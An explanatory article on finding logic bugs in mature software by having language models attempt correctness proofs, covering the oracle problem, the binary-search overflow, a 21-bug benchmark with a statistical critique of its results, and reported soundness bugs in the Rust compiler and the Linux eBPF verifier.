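# Finding real bugs in mature software by having language models reason towards proofs: what has been shown and how far to trust it

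## What does it mean to look for a bug by trying to prove code correct?

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave incorrectly on some input. Programmers mostly look for bugs by reading code or running it. A less common way is to try to prove that the code always behaves correctly. Where a step in the argument can't be justified, there may be a bug. For decades this was slow work for specialists. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now read a large program and attempt such an argument.

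To call a program's behaviour wrong, we need some idea of what would be right. A specification states what the program is supposed to do. An invariant is a narrower rule that must hold whenever the program reaches a given point. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) works through the invariants of a bitset, which stores a set of whole numbers as a row of bits packed into 64-bit words. There must be enough words to hold every number the set might contain, and the leftover bits at the end of the last word must be zero. Users of the bitset never see those leftover bits, but a stray 1 there could make the routine that tests whether one set lies inside another return a wrong answer.

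A minority of bugs are vulnerabilities, meaning that an attacker can use them to break a security guarantee, for instance by reading another user's files.

Bugs are hard to find in mature software, meaning programs that have been in wide use for years and that people have already reviewed and tested heavily. One example is the database engine SQLite, where bugs are "legendarily rare" according to Antithesis, a software-testing company. SQLite version 3.51.3 fixed a data race that had been there since 2010. In a data race, two parts of a running program use the same data at once, and the outcome depends on their timing. SQLite's developers had never seen this one happen by itself and had to add special test code to trigger it.

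### Why crashes are easy to notice and logic bugs are not

Finding a bug by running a program requires an input that triggers the bug and an oracle, which is whatever decides that the program's behaviour on that input is wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (what the tester feeds in and what comes out) to true or false, so it may give no verdict in some cases. According to the survey, researchers have spent decades on generating inputs automatically and put much less effort into oracles. Most software has no full specification, so a person often has to check the output by hand.

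Recognizing a crash as a bug doesn't require such a person. Barr and colleagues count a crash as an implicit oracle because it is wrong for almost any program. Fuzzing relies on this by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Sanitizers help fuzzing catch errors that might not cause a crash, by making a program stop and report when it misuses memory or breaks a rule of the programming language. Without one, a program that reads past the end of a block of memory may keep running.

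All of this covers what the database researcher Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls universal properties, the rules that every program should follow. He distinguishes them from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Suppose a vote-counting program counts some ballots twice. It accesses no forbidden memory and never crashes, but its total is wrong. A fuzzer could feed it a million ballots and raise no alarm. This is a logic bug, a violation of a program's intended rules that often causes no crash or other automatic alarm. These rules are often unwritten, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from the company that develops the Claude models, describes them as implicit.

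Fuzzing can find logic bugs if someone builds an oracle for them. A contractor for SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes doing this for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. His fuzzer generated random programs, ran each one through part of a compiler, and checked that it still did the same thing. In a few weeks it found five bugs in one component of LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. Compilers are unusually easy to check this way because the original program defines the correct behavior, whereas a vote counter has no such reference.

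Fuzzing can also miss the inputs that trigger a bug, even after years. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on projects whose fuzzers had used millions of hours of CPU time, and the model still found serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old.

### What a failed proof tells the prover

A proof attempt breaks the claim that a program is correct, which is too big to check all at once, into smaller claims. One might be that a variable is never negative at a certain point, and another that a list is still sorted after a certain loop. Each concerns a few lines of code and can be argued from the claims before it. The attempt also forces the prover to state rules that nobody wrote down, so it can work even where there is no oracle, meaning no independent way to tell whether the program's output is right.

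Eventually, a proof attempt gets stuck on some claim. The claim may be true but hard to prove, or it may be false, in which case there is probably a bug. The two cases look much the same to whoever is attempting the proof. Christakis, Leino and colleagues, who built debugging aids for the program verifier Dafny, write that a failed attempt can yield genuine errors, spurious warnings and timeouts, and that telling the genuine from the spurious is part of the main challenge. Dafny's documentation warns that a program can pass verification once and then fail or time out after a small edit or a change in the version of Dafny. A stuck proof is therefore a reason to look for a bug, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

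A counterexample confirms a suspected bug. It is a concrete input or program that shows the claimed property to be false, and anyone can run it to check. In a quiz on faulty programs in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a single failing case was enough to rule out each wrong version. Version six required an argument that the program was correct, because no number of passing cases would be enough. For the same reason, failing to find a counterexample does not show that a claim is true.

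### The midpoint of a binary search

The programs in that quiz were all attempts at binary search, a textbook method for finding a value in a sorted list. Binary search keeps two positions, low and high, and looks at the entry midway between them. If that entry is too small, low moves to just past the midpoint, and if it is too large, high moves to just before it. The search stops when it finds the value or has no entries left to check. In *Extra, Extra*, the software engineer Bloch (2006) printed the version he had written for Java's standard library. It computes the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`.

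A proof that this works could use the following invariant: if the value is in the list at all, it lies somewhere from low to high. The smaller claims are then:

1. The invariant holds at the start, when low and high mark the two ends of the list.
2. Moving low or high past the midpoint keeps it true, because the list is sorted.
3. The midpoint is never below low or above high.
4. Every pass shrinks the range, so the search ends.

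The proof depends on the claim about the midpoint. If that claim were false, the program might look at a position that does not exist, and the range might never shrink. In ordinary arithmetic the claim is obvious, because the average of two numbers lies between them.

Java's standard integers have 32 bits, however, and the largest is 2,147,483,647. Suppose low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,800,000,000. Their sum ought to be 3,000,000,000, which does not fit, so it wraps around and comes out 2^32 too small, at −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648. The program then asks for the entry at a negative position, and Java halts it with an error. In C the result is unpredictable. (A search through the whole of a list that long would overflow sooner, on its second pass, if the value lay in the upper half.)

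Bloch had learned the algorithm from Jon Bentley, whose book *Programming Pearls* contains a binary search with the same bug, even though Bentley had both proved it correct and tested it. In his proof, Bentley assumed that the midpoint line computes the average of the two bounds, rounded down. That is true for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but the program used machine integers, and the sum of two large bounds can exceed their maximum.

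A prover who had asked whether low + high fits in a signed 32-bit integer would have got stuck at once, because nothing in the code guarantees it. The failure would also have suggested testing a list long enough for the sum to exceed 2,147,483,647, which takes about a billion entries. The proof attempt finds the bug only if the prover checks that the sum fits instead of assuming it, and that assumption is easy to make without noticing.

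Testing had missed the bug because triggering it took a list of a billion entries, which Bloch writes was inconceivable in the 1980s. Java reports an error when the bug occurs, so a test with a list that long would have caught it. Bloch's own version was in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

One fix is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which in the example gives 1,200,000,000 + 300,000,000 and never produces a number above high. Bloch proposed a different line for C and C++, but corrected it in 2008 after a reader, Antoine Trux, pointed out that it still added two signed numbers and that the C standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows.

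Crichton ran into the same problem in 2026. The short formula for the number of words in his bitset adds 63 to the size of the set, then divides by 64. In Rust, a language with fixed-size integers, that sum overflows when the size is less than 63 below the maximum. He was using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that rules out overflow, so he had to write a clumsier formula. The short formula worked in Lean, a programming language and proof checker whose natural numbers have no upper limit. A tool like Verus would also have rejected Bentley's midpoint calculation.

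### Four forms, from loose to strict

Bentley's proof was an argument in a book, for people to read. Others leave the checking to a machine, in whole or in part.

| Form | Who writes the claim | Who or what checks it | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | The model, in ordinary language; a person may supply the invariants | The model itself, another model or a human reader | A step has no good justification, so there may be a bug |
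| Property-based test | A programmer or a model, as a short piece of code | A tool that runs the program on generated inputs | A concrete input breaks the property; the program or the property is wrong |
| Bounded model checking | A programmer or a model, in a formal language | A tool that searches all behaviours up to a fixed limit | A concrete run of the program, or of a formal model of it, breaks the property |
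| Machine-checked proof | A person or a model, who must supply the proof as well | A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq | The proof has a gap or the claim is false; the rejection alone does not settle which |

An informal correctness proof has the fewest requirements. It needs no formal specification or special tools, and a model can attempt one for almost any code it can read. However, there is no mechanical check that the argument is sound. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, describes having coding agents (models that work on software using tools) record why they believe a requirement holds and which files they relied on. An automatic check can confirm that the record exists and that the files have not changed since, but it cannot check the reasons. His remedy is to have other agents review the reasons later.

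A property-based test doesn't cover every input, but it runs the real program. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, illustrates the method with sorting. An ordinary test checks that sorting the list 1, 3, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. A property-based test states that each entry in any sorted result is no larger than the next, and a tool called Hypothesis generates lists to find one whose result violates this. The property doesn't fully specify sorting, because a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

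A property can also be too strict. When Maaz and colleagues had a model write such tests for popular Python packages, it reported that a date library's Easter function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday under the Julian calendar. The function did return those dates, but the maintainers replied that it was behaving as they intended, because of differences between calendar systems. A counterexample shows that the code violates the property as written, which is a bug in the code only if the property was the right one.

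Bounded model checking examines every state a program can reach within a set number of steps. *Formal*, a small open-source property checker, applies this to a puzzle with two water jugs, one holding five units and the other three. It checks that neither jug ever holds more than its capacity, and reports that this "held in every state up to depth 10". That covered 16 states, which are all the states the puzzle can reach. A real program usually has far too many states to check them all, and a search that stops at ten steps will miss a bug that takes eleven to appear. When *Formal* finds a violation, it returns a shortest sequence of steps that leads to it.

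A machine-checked proof places no limit on the inputs, and its validity doesn't depend on the cleverness or honesty of whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that such proofs suit language models well, because the checker will reject a nonsensical proof and the model can try again. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that an accepted proof shows only that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, which may not match the program or what its users want.

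For most of the field's history, the objection to such proofs was how much work they took. The usual point of comparison is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose developers completed its first correctness proof in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann says the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of code in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of the kernel. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives about 25 person-years, which includes designing and writing the kernel.

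Verifying seL4 uncovered 144 bugs in its C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before verification began in earnest. But seL4 was new code then, so we can infer little from the ratio about what proof would find in a program that millions of people had already used for a decade. Few owners of such programs would have paid for half a person-day of work per line to find out. Kleppmann writes that for most systems, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs. That calculation is now changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

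## How many known logic bugs can a model find by arguing that code is correct?

Most logic bugs have no oracle, but those that developers have already fixed do, because the fixed program shows the correct output. A researcher can hide the fix, ask a model to find the bug in the old code, and check the answer automatically. Anthropic built a benchmark this way and used it to compare informal correctness proofs with three other methods.

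The benchmark has 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine come from SQLite, eight from image-png (a Rust library for PNG images), and three from zstd and one from Brotli, which both compress data (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*).

In agentic code review, a model with tools reads the source code and reports suspected bugs, without instructions to prove anything. In LLM-assisted fuzzing, a large language model (LLM) writes checks that let the fuzzer detect wrong answers as well as crashes. LLM-driven symbolic execution pairs the model with an engine that runs the program on symbols instead of actual values and uses a solver to check whether any real input could break a stated property. For Bloch's binary search, the engine could treat low and high as unknowns and solve for a pair whose sum is too big for a 32-bit integer.

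Anthropic ran each method in two settings. In the blind trials, the model received only the source code and had to infer which invariant the bug violates. In the informed trials, the researchers also gave it the invariant.

### What counts as finding a bug

For each bug, the model received the source code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After each run, a grader ran both the unpatched and the patched program on those inputs. The run succeeded if any input produced a different return value or output in the two versions. Each method had three runs per bug, and the bug counted as found if at least one run succeeded.

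Bloch's binary search would fit this scheme. The old and new versions return the same position on a short list, but on a list of a billion entries or more, the old version can halt with an error where the new one returns an answer. A model that submitted such a list would get credit.

The grader doesn't check the model's explanation. According to Pogorelec, the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the violated invariant. That assumption is reasonable but can fail, most obviously when a model triggers the bug by luck. Three runs allow 3,000 inputs. If one in 1,000 of the inputs a model might plausibly try would trigger a given bug, 3,000 independent tries would hit it about 95% of the time, without any understanding of the code. If the share is one in 100,000, the chance drops to 3%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for most bugs that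 survived years of use in SQLite, since people would soon notice if one ordinary query in a thousand returned a wrong answer.

Fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials, which also suggests that luck alone finds few of these bugs. But fuzzing is an imperfect control, because a fuzzer can trigger a logic bug without detecting it. A better control would be to submit 3,000 ordinary inputs per bug, chosen without any reasoning, and count how many of the 21 bugs they reveal.

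A model can also submit an input that triggers a bug even though its explanation of the bug is wrong. For example, it might suspect that an image decoder mishandles a rare kind of PNG file, misunderstand why, and submit a file of that kind that happens to trigger a different fault nearby. The model might instead remember the bug from its training data, a possibility that Anthropic tested separately.

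Scores can also be too low, because a blind run that counts as a failure may have found something real. A model gets no credit if it identifies the violated rule but can't construct an input that triggers the bug, or if it finds a different bug. The second case was common, and the same work turned up 316 bugs outside the benchmark.

The scoring doesn't penalize false alarms either. A model that submits 999 useless inputs and one good one scores the same as a model that submits only the good one. A maintainer would have to examine all 1,000 without a patched version to help sort them. The benchmark therefore measures what share of the known bugs a method can find, not how far to trust any single report.

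### Results for the four methods

Anthropic tested all four methods with Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models.

| Method | Blind trials | Informed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 spotted by reading; the engine confirmed 2 |

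The model spotted the 13 bugs while reading the source code, as Pogorelec explains, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them. The other 11 are further evidence of what the model can find by reading. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) gives 13 as the score for symbolic execution, without qualification.

Symbolic execution struggles with large programs because every branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths through the code. Thirty such branches in a row allow more than a billion paths. Engines can prune paths, but compression libraries and databases contain a great many branches. It is less clear why the model spotted only 13 bugs in these trials when it found 20 by code review with the same hints. Perhaps it put effort into setting up the engine that would otherwise have gone into reading the code.

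The fuzzing score reflects the missing oracle more than it reflects fuzzing itself. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, describes a logic bug in Rust's regex library, which searches text for patterns. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text `zabb`, an older version returned `b` as the first match, although the whole text matches. Another programmer's fuzzer had missed this because it had no oracle to compare against. matklad wrote his own small fuzzer, which found a different bug in that version and then the one he was looking for. He considers comparing an algorithm's answers with known right ones the most important technique for testing it. The right answers can come, for instance, from a second version that is slower but simpler.

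### Is 11 really better than 8?

Anthropic summarizes the study by saying that "the simplest methods worked best". The results support this well if the simple methods are code review and informal proof, which need neither a fuzzer nor an engine, but we can't tell from it which of the two is better.

All the methods were tested on the same 21 bugs, so we can compare any two by looking only at the bugs that one found and the other missed. In the blind trials, code review found 11 bugs and fuzzing found none. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times, as often as 11 coin tosses all land the same way. For informal proofs against fuzzing, the figure is one in 128. Both figures also hold against symbolic execution, which found none of the bugs in the blind trials either.

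Code review found 11 bugs and informal proof found eight, but that difference is too small to show that either method is better, however much their findings overlapped. The overlap that most favours code review is that it found all eight of the bugs that informal proof found, and three more. If the methods were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that the same method found all three of the bugs that the other missed. If instead code review alone found six bugs and informal proof alone found three, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. Researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they call a difference real.

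If we treat the 21 bugs as a random sample of similar bugs, a score of 11 is compatible with a true success rate of about 32% to 72%, and a score of 8 with about 21% to 59%. A benchmark would need around 50 bugs to detect a gap of this size four times out of five if the higher-scoring method found every bug the other did, and around 190 if the two methods' successes were independent.

Counting a bug as found if the model finds it in at least one of three runs adds some noise. A bug that the model finds in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of being counted. If Anthropic repeated the experiment with the same model, several such bugs could enter or leave the totals, and code review and informal proof might well swap ranks. Someone who ran the model only once on each program should also expect to find fewer than 11 bugs.

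In the informed trials, the two methods differ by one bug. Both score so close to the maximum that the benchmark could hardly distinguish them even if one were much better at finding harder bugs.

### From 8 to 21

Supplying the invariant made a much larger difference than the choice between the two methods. With it, informal proofs found the same 8 bugs as before plus 13 more, a result that would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times. Code review went from 11 bugs to 20, which is also unlikely to be luck. There is only weak evidence that a stated invariant helps proofs more than code review, though this would make sense because a proof needs a claim to work on. The gain for proofs was only four bugs larger, and code review had less room to improve because it started higher.

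The model seems to have failed in the blind trials because it didn't know which invariant to check. Once it had the invariant, the same model, working on the same code with the same limit on inputs, constructed a triggering input for every bug. So the code probably wasn't too complicated for it, or the inputs too hard to build.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* gives an example of how a reader can miss the right rule. A function in image-processing software checks that the pixel format a user supplies suits the colour space the program expects, and it does this by comparing colour models. Two formats with the same colour model normally have the same number of channels (such as red, green and blue), and the memory operations that follow rely on those numbers matching. However, one special "any" value makes the check succeed without comparing channels. An LLM agent that reads the code marks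 the function as secure because the check looks sensible.

In effect, the agent has verified that the format must pass the check, when it needed to verify that the two channel counts must be equal. An agent that started from the channel counts would have to ask whether every way of passing the check guarantees that they are equal, and the special value would stand out. Bentley made a similar mistake with the midpoint.

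Maaz and colleagues found the same weakness when a model wrote property-based tests for Python packages. The model drew its properties from function names, comments, documentation and the way other code called a function. They judged models to be particularly good at this, but wrote that deriving properties from code with subtle or complex semantics "remains difficult". Where the code depends on an implicit assumption, only the maintainers can decide which property is correct. A model can infer a rule from hints in the surrounding text, but in mature software people have had years to check the rules that are easy to see.

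### What the invariant gives away

The informed trials may overstate how well the model finds bugs. Giving it an invariant written for a known bug also reveals that the rule is worth checking, which in a benchmark of known bugs effectively reveals that the code breaks it. A large program has a huge number of rules and obeys almost all of them, so picking out the one it breaks is a large part of the work of finding the bug.

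The invariant given as a hint may also reveal where the bug is. For example, Bloch's binary search should satisfy both "The search returns the right position for every sorted list" and "The sum of low and high must fit in a 32-bit integer." The first gives almost no help in finding the bug, while the second identifies the faulty line and what is wrong with it. A score of 21 out of 21 would be impressive if the hints resembled the first, but much less so if they resembled the second.

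So the increase from 8 to 21 doesn't isolate the skill of inferring invariants. In a blind trial, the model has to think of the rule, choose it over hundreds of others and reach the relevant part of the code before it stops. A supplied invariant helps with all three. I would read the result differently if the model had received twenty true invariants of which the code violated one, because it would still have had to choose among them.

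*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a smaller benchmark from outside Anthropic with a similar result. The blogger collected nine security bugs that an earlier Mythos model had found, took the code from just before each fix, and had models look for the bugs without hints. Several models can identify all nine when told where to look and what to look for. This is partly by design, since the set includes only bugs that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, could recognize when pointed to them. Still, it shows that recognizing a bug with this help is much easier than finding it without. matklad makes a similar concession about his regex fuzzer, calling his own argument "very weak" because he knew exactly which bug he was looking for.

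Informed trials resemble one real situation, in which developers know the rules their code should follow. *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions. The blockchain's developers wanted to be sure that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when the network executes it. They could write this rule down without knowing of any bug, and it doesn't point to a line of code. Developers who give a model such a rule provide some of the help it gets in the informed trials, but they don't tell it that the rule is broken. Their results would probably fall between the blind and informed scores.

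### Newer models find more

Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Opus 4.5 found five, according to Pogorelec, while Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. Mythos 5 found 11, which puts it between the older and newer models.

The score tripled in about a year, from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The coin-toss comparison supports a real difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.2, since a gap of ten bugs would occur by chance only about one time in 24, even with the overlap least favourable to Mythos 5.2. The order of the newest models is much less certain. The four-bug gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would occur by chance at least one time in eight, and the two-bug gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos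 5.2 is very weak evidence of a difference.

In these results, the choice of model matters more than the choice between code review and informal proof. But the comparison between models covers only code review, so it doesn't show whether newer models have improved as much at informal proofs. The rise could come from better reasoning, from newer models' more recent training data, or from both. Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs.

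*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that recent models can identify logic bugs without human guidance or specialized tools. The blind trials support this, subject to the reservation about memory, but the best model still missed six of the 21 bugs with three attempts at each.

### Four projects, chosen and tested by one company

SQLite and image-png account for 17 of the 21 bugs. Bugs from the same project tend to involve the same programmers and the same kind of data, so a model that understands PNG files well could find several bugs for that one reason. The 21 results therefore provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would, and the ranges given above for the true success rates are, if anything, too narrow. The three bugs from zstd and one from Brotli show almost nothing about compression libraries in particular.

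The grading also restricts the set, because it works best for programs that always return the same output for a given input. The data race in SQLite would be hard to grade this way, because the old and new versions would nearly always return the same output. Scores on this benchmark are weak evidence of how well a model finds bugs that depend on timing, on several users or on a particular machine, though such bugs are important in practice.

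Anthropic also chose the bugs, supplied the invariants and ran the trials, and it sells the models. This doesn't make the counts wrong. The grader compares program outputs, so it is less open to bias than a person judging whether an explanation sounds right. Bias could more easily enter through the choices Anthropic made beforehand, especially how much each invariant reveals.

Repeating the work with the strongest model requires Anthropic's cooperation, because organizations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model and is open to everyone, but it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. The blogger's benchmark is also not fully independent of Anthropic, since its nine bugs come from the company's list of Mythos discoveries and Claude wrote most of the test suite.

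## What new bugs has informal proof turned up?

Developers had already fixed every bug in the benchmark, and finding unreported bugs is a harder test. According to Faisal, Anthropic credits proof attempts with finding several dozen new bugs in the Rust compiler and more than 100 in the eBPF verifier, a part of the Linux kernel.

The compiler and the verifier are both checkers that accept or reject other programs. If a checker rejects a harmless program, the programmer has the nuisance of rewriting it. If it accepts a program it should reject, it has a soundness bug, and nobody gets a warning.

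### Rust's promise about memory

In a language like C, a program can give a block of memory back to the system and then use it again by mistake. Programmers call this a use-after-free. The program then reads whatever happens to be in that memory now, or crashes, as Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, explains. Rust's main selling point is that this can't happen in safe code, which is code without the keyword `unsafe`. (Programmers use the keyword for operations that the compiler can't check, and take responsibility for them.)

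The compiler enforces this before the program runs. Every value in Rust has one owner, such as a variable or a list, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the value, which means using it through a reference without owning it. The borrow checker, the part of the compiler that tracks these references, rejects any program in which a reference might outlast its value. For example, it rejects a function that makes a list, takes a reference to the first entry, discards the list and then reads the entry. A C compiler will usually accept the equivalent code.

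Hellerstein calls this approach "correct by construction" because the property holds for every program the compiler accepts. A single accepted program that violates the property disproves this claim.

The promise also depends on Rust's standard library, which contains a lot of `unsafe` code. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find cases there in which entirely safe code can trigger undefined behaviour, meaning that the language's rules no longer determine what the program does. One recurring cause was library code that relied on a user's code being correct. Anthropic, by contrast, looked for bugs in the compiler.

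### Five lines of safe Rust

Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, which means roughly that a program never treats a piece of memory as something it isn't. The attempt produced dozens of counterexamples. Faisal describes one, a five-line program with no `unsafe` code.

The program uses an array of arrays, which we can picture as a grid made of rows. The grid holds a boxed integer, meaning that Rust keeps the number in a separate block of memory and the row holds only its address. To pick out an entry, a program gives two indexes, one for the row and one for the position within it. An index doesn't have to be a plain number. It can be a calculation that runs other code first, and the bug depends on this:

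1. The program begins to take a reference to an entry and has already chosen the row.
2. To work out the second index, it runs some more code, which moves the row out of the grid and discards it. This frees the boxed integer.
3. The program finishes taking the reference, which now points to freed memory.

The borrow checker should have rejected the program because the second step discarded a row that the program was already borrowing from. But the checker didn't link the move to the borrow.

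Few programmers would write an index that destroys the row it is indexing, which may be why nobody had noticed the bug. But a proof that references never outlast their values has to cover every kind of expression the language allows, including odd ones like this.

### The public record of issue 160525

The bug is issue 160525 in the Rust project's public tracker. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, filed it on August 4, 2026, after developers who know Rust well had checked the program. Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust programs, also reported a use-after-free. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes Miri's checks as dynamic, meaning they happen while the program runs. Miri is therefore an oracle here, and its confirmation doesn't depend on Claude's argument being right.

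Members of the Rust community then used bisection, a binary search for the first bad build, to trace the bug to the version that introduced it. The project publishes a test build of the compiler every night, and about a dozen tests are enough to search the roughly 2,660 nights between April 2019 and August 2026.

The bisection ended at the build of April 23, 2019, which switched on a feature called non-lexical lifetimes. Under the older rules, a borrow often lasted until the end of the surrounding block of code, even if the program had stopped using the reference. The newer rules end the borrow after the last use, so the compiler can accept more correct programs. The bisection suggests that the change also made the compiler accept this incorrect one.

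Issue 160525 was still open on December 3, 2026, and a contributor was working on a fix. Rust's developers have fixed some of the other bugs Claude found and are still dealing with the rest. Of the several dozen bugs, Faisal identifies only 160525 by number, so readers can't easily look up the others.

Rust's developers already knew that the compiler had soundness bugs, and Faisal reports that around 178 similar issues are open. Claude's several dozen would be a sizable addition, though the 178 may already include some of them. Other people are still reporting such bugs too. jsnell's October 2026 report, *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, describes another case of safe code that can read freed memory. A programmer can declare that part of a data structure accepts only long-lived data, but the compiler let a program store a short-lived reference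 there. According to Owen, the Rust project considers that bug high priority and says it is 11 years old.

### Why Anthropic doesn't call the Rust bugs vulnerabilities

Anthropic stresses that the Rust findings are bugs and not security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. The five-line program can do harm only if a programmer puts something like it into real software, and a programmer who wants to do harm usually has simpler ways. Owen reports that the Rust project takes a similar view of jsnell's bug: exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code, so accidental damage is unlikely.

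Some risk remains because people tend to trust safe code. Anthropic notes that the example could introduce type confusion into code that looks type-safe. Type confusion means a program treats one kind of data as another, for instance a number as a memory address. A malicious contributor might be able to hide such a flaw in code that reviewers consider low-risk.

The danger would be much greater for a service that ran strangers' Rust programs and relied only on the compiler to prevent them from doing harm. Linux does something similar with eBPF programs.

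### What the eBPF verifier decides

eBPF lets users supply small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or to measure performance. Code inside the kernel can normally reach all of the machine's memory. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, the verifier therefore has to decide whether the program is safe. Among other things, the program must read and write only memory that it has permission to use.

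The verifier examines a program without running it and tracks which values each register (a slot that holds one value) could contain at each point. If the program reads from a table of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15, the verifier has to establish that the entry number is always in that range when the program reaches the read. This condition is an invariant, and in effect the verifier attempts a small proof about every program it receives. It rejects any program for which it can't complete the proof, even a harmless one.

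A soundness bug can make the verifier's record wrong. If the record gives a range of 0 to 15 but the real value can be 200, the kernel will run a program that reads far outside the table. An attacker who can load such a program might read secrets from the kernel's memory or take over the machine.

BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a bug of this sort. (CVE is the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) When a register received a new value, the verifier should have replaced the old range with the new one, but it kept only the overlap between them. If a register had held exactly 0 and could now hold anything from −5 to 0, the verifier kept only 0 and so treated an uncertain value as known.

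A program may have a huge number of possible paths, so the verifier skips a path if it has already checked an equivalent one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009* describes an error that could make the verifier skip paths that were not equivalent to any it had checked, and so accept unsafe programs.

The effect on security also depends on who can load eBPF programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* covers another error in skipping paths. Red Hat rated the bug Moderate because its version of Linux lets only root, the administrator account, use eBPF. An attacker who already controls that account has less to gain.

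These three entries show what soundness bugs in the verifier look like, but none of them credits Claude, so they aren't evidence for Anthropic's total.

### One patched bug and a hundred others

Anthropic says Claude found more than 100 soundness bugs in the verifier using the same proof technique. Faisal and Antipov both identify only one by number, CVE-2026-98041, which has a patch. Antipov writes that the bug dated from 2020 and allowed local privilege escalation, so someone with an ordinary account on the machine could gain privileges they shouldn't have.

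The verifier has a rule that a pointer (a memory address) is never null (zero). The bug arose because the verifier also applied this rule to comparisons that look at only the lower 32 bits. Those bits can all be zero even when the full 64-bit number is not, as with 4,294,967,296. As a result, the verifier accepted programs that read memory unsafely. Bentley's midpoint proof had a similar gap.

Readers of these accounts can look up only one of the more than 100 bugs. The others have some indirect support, since Antipov says the kernel's developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes in recent months. Linux publishes its source code and change history, so more of these fixes are probably public already, but counting them would require knowing which ones came from Anthropic's reports.

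The total also depends on what counts as one bug, since a mistake that affects addition, subtraction and multiplication could count as one or three. CVE-2026-98041 is good evidence that a proof attempt can find a real vulnerability in old kernel code, but we mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the total.

### Why checkers make good targets

A checker is meant to accept only safe programs, so its main invariant is clear from its purpose. The model doesn't have to guess the invariant, whereas in the blind trials it did. Knowing the invariant also doesn't show the model where any bug is, whereas the hints in the informed trials may have.

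The rule also splits into smaller claims. For the eBPF verifier, one claim is that a register's real value always lies within the recorded range. The prover can check this separately for each kind of instruction, often by reading only a small part of the code. Different developers have added checks as eBPF gained features, so there are many such claims and many places where one could be false.

A failed proof step gives a good indication of what program to write as a test. If the checker accepts the program and the program then breaks the rule, it is a counterexample, with little room to argue about whether the behaviour was intended. By contrast, only the maintainers could say which dates were correct for the Easter function that Maaz and colleagues tested.

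Ordinary testing has trouble finding such programs. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii describe this problem for Alive2, which checks whether LLVM's optimizations preserve what a program does. They could look for false alarms by giving Alive2 many optimizations and examining each error it reported. To find missed alarms, they needed pairs of functions that look alike but behave differently, and LLVM rarely produces such pairs because almost all of its optimizations are correct.

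Regehr and Livinskii modified a random program generator to make a small change to each function. They ran both versions and discarded the pairs that behaved the same, which left pairs that Alive2 ought to reject. This works when a small random change is likely to produce a useful test. A generator would probably take a very long time to produce an index that discards its own row, but a prover who gets stuck on index expressions has a reason to try one.

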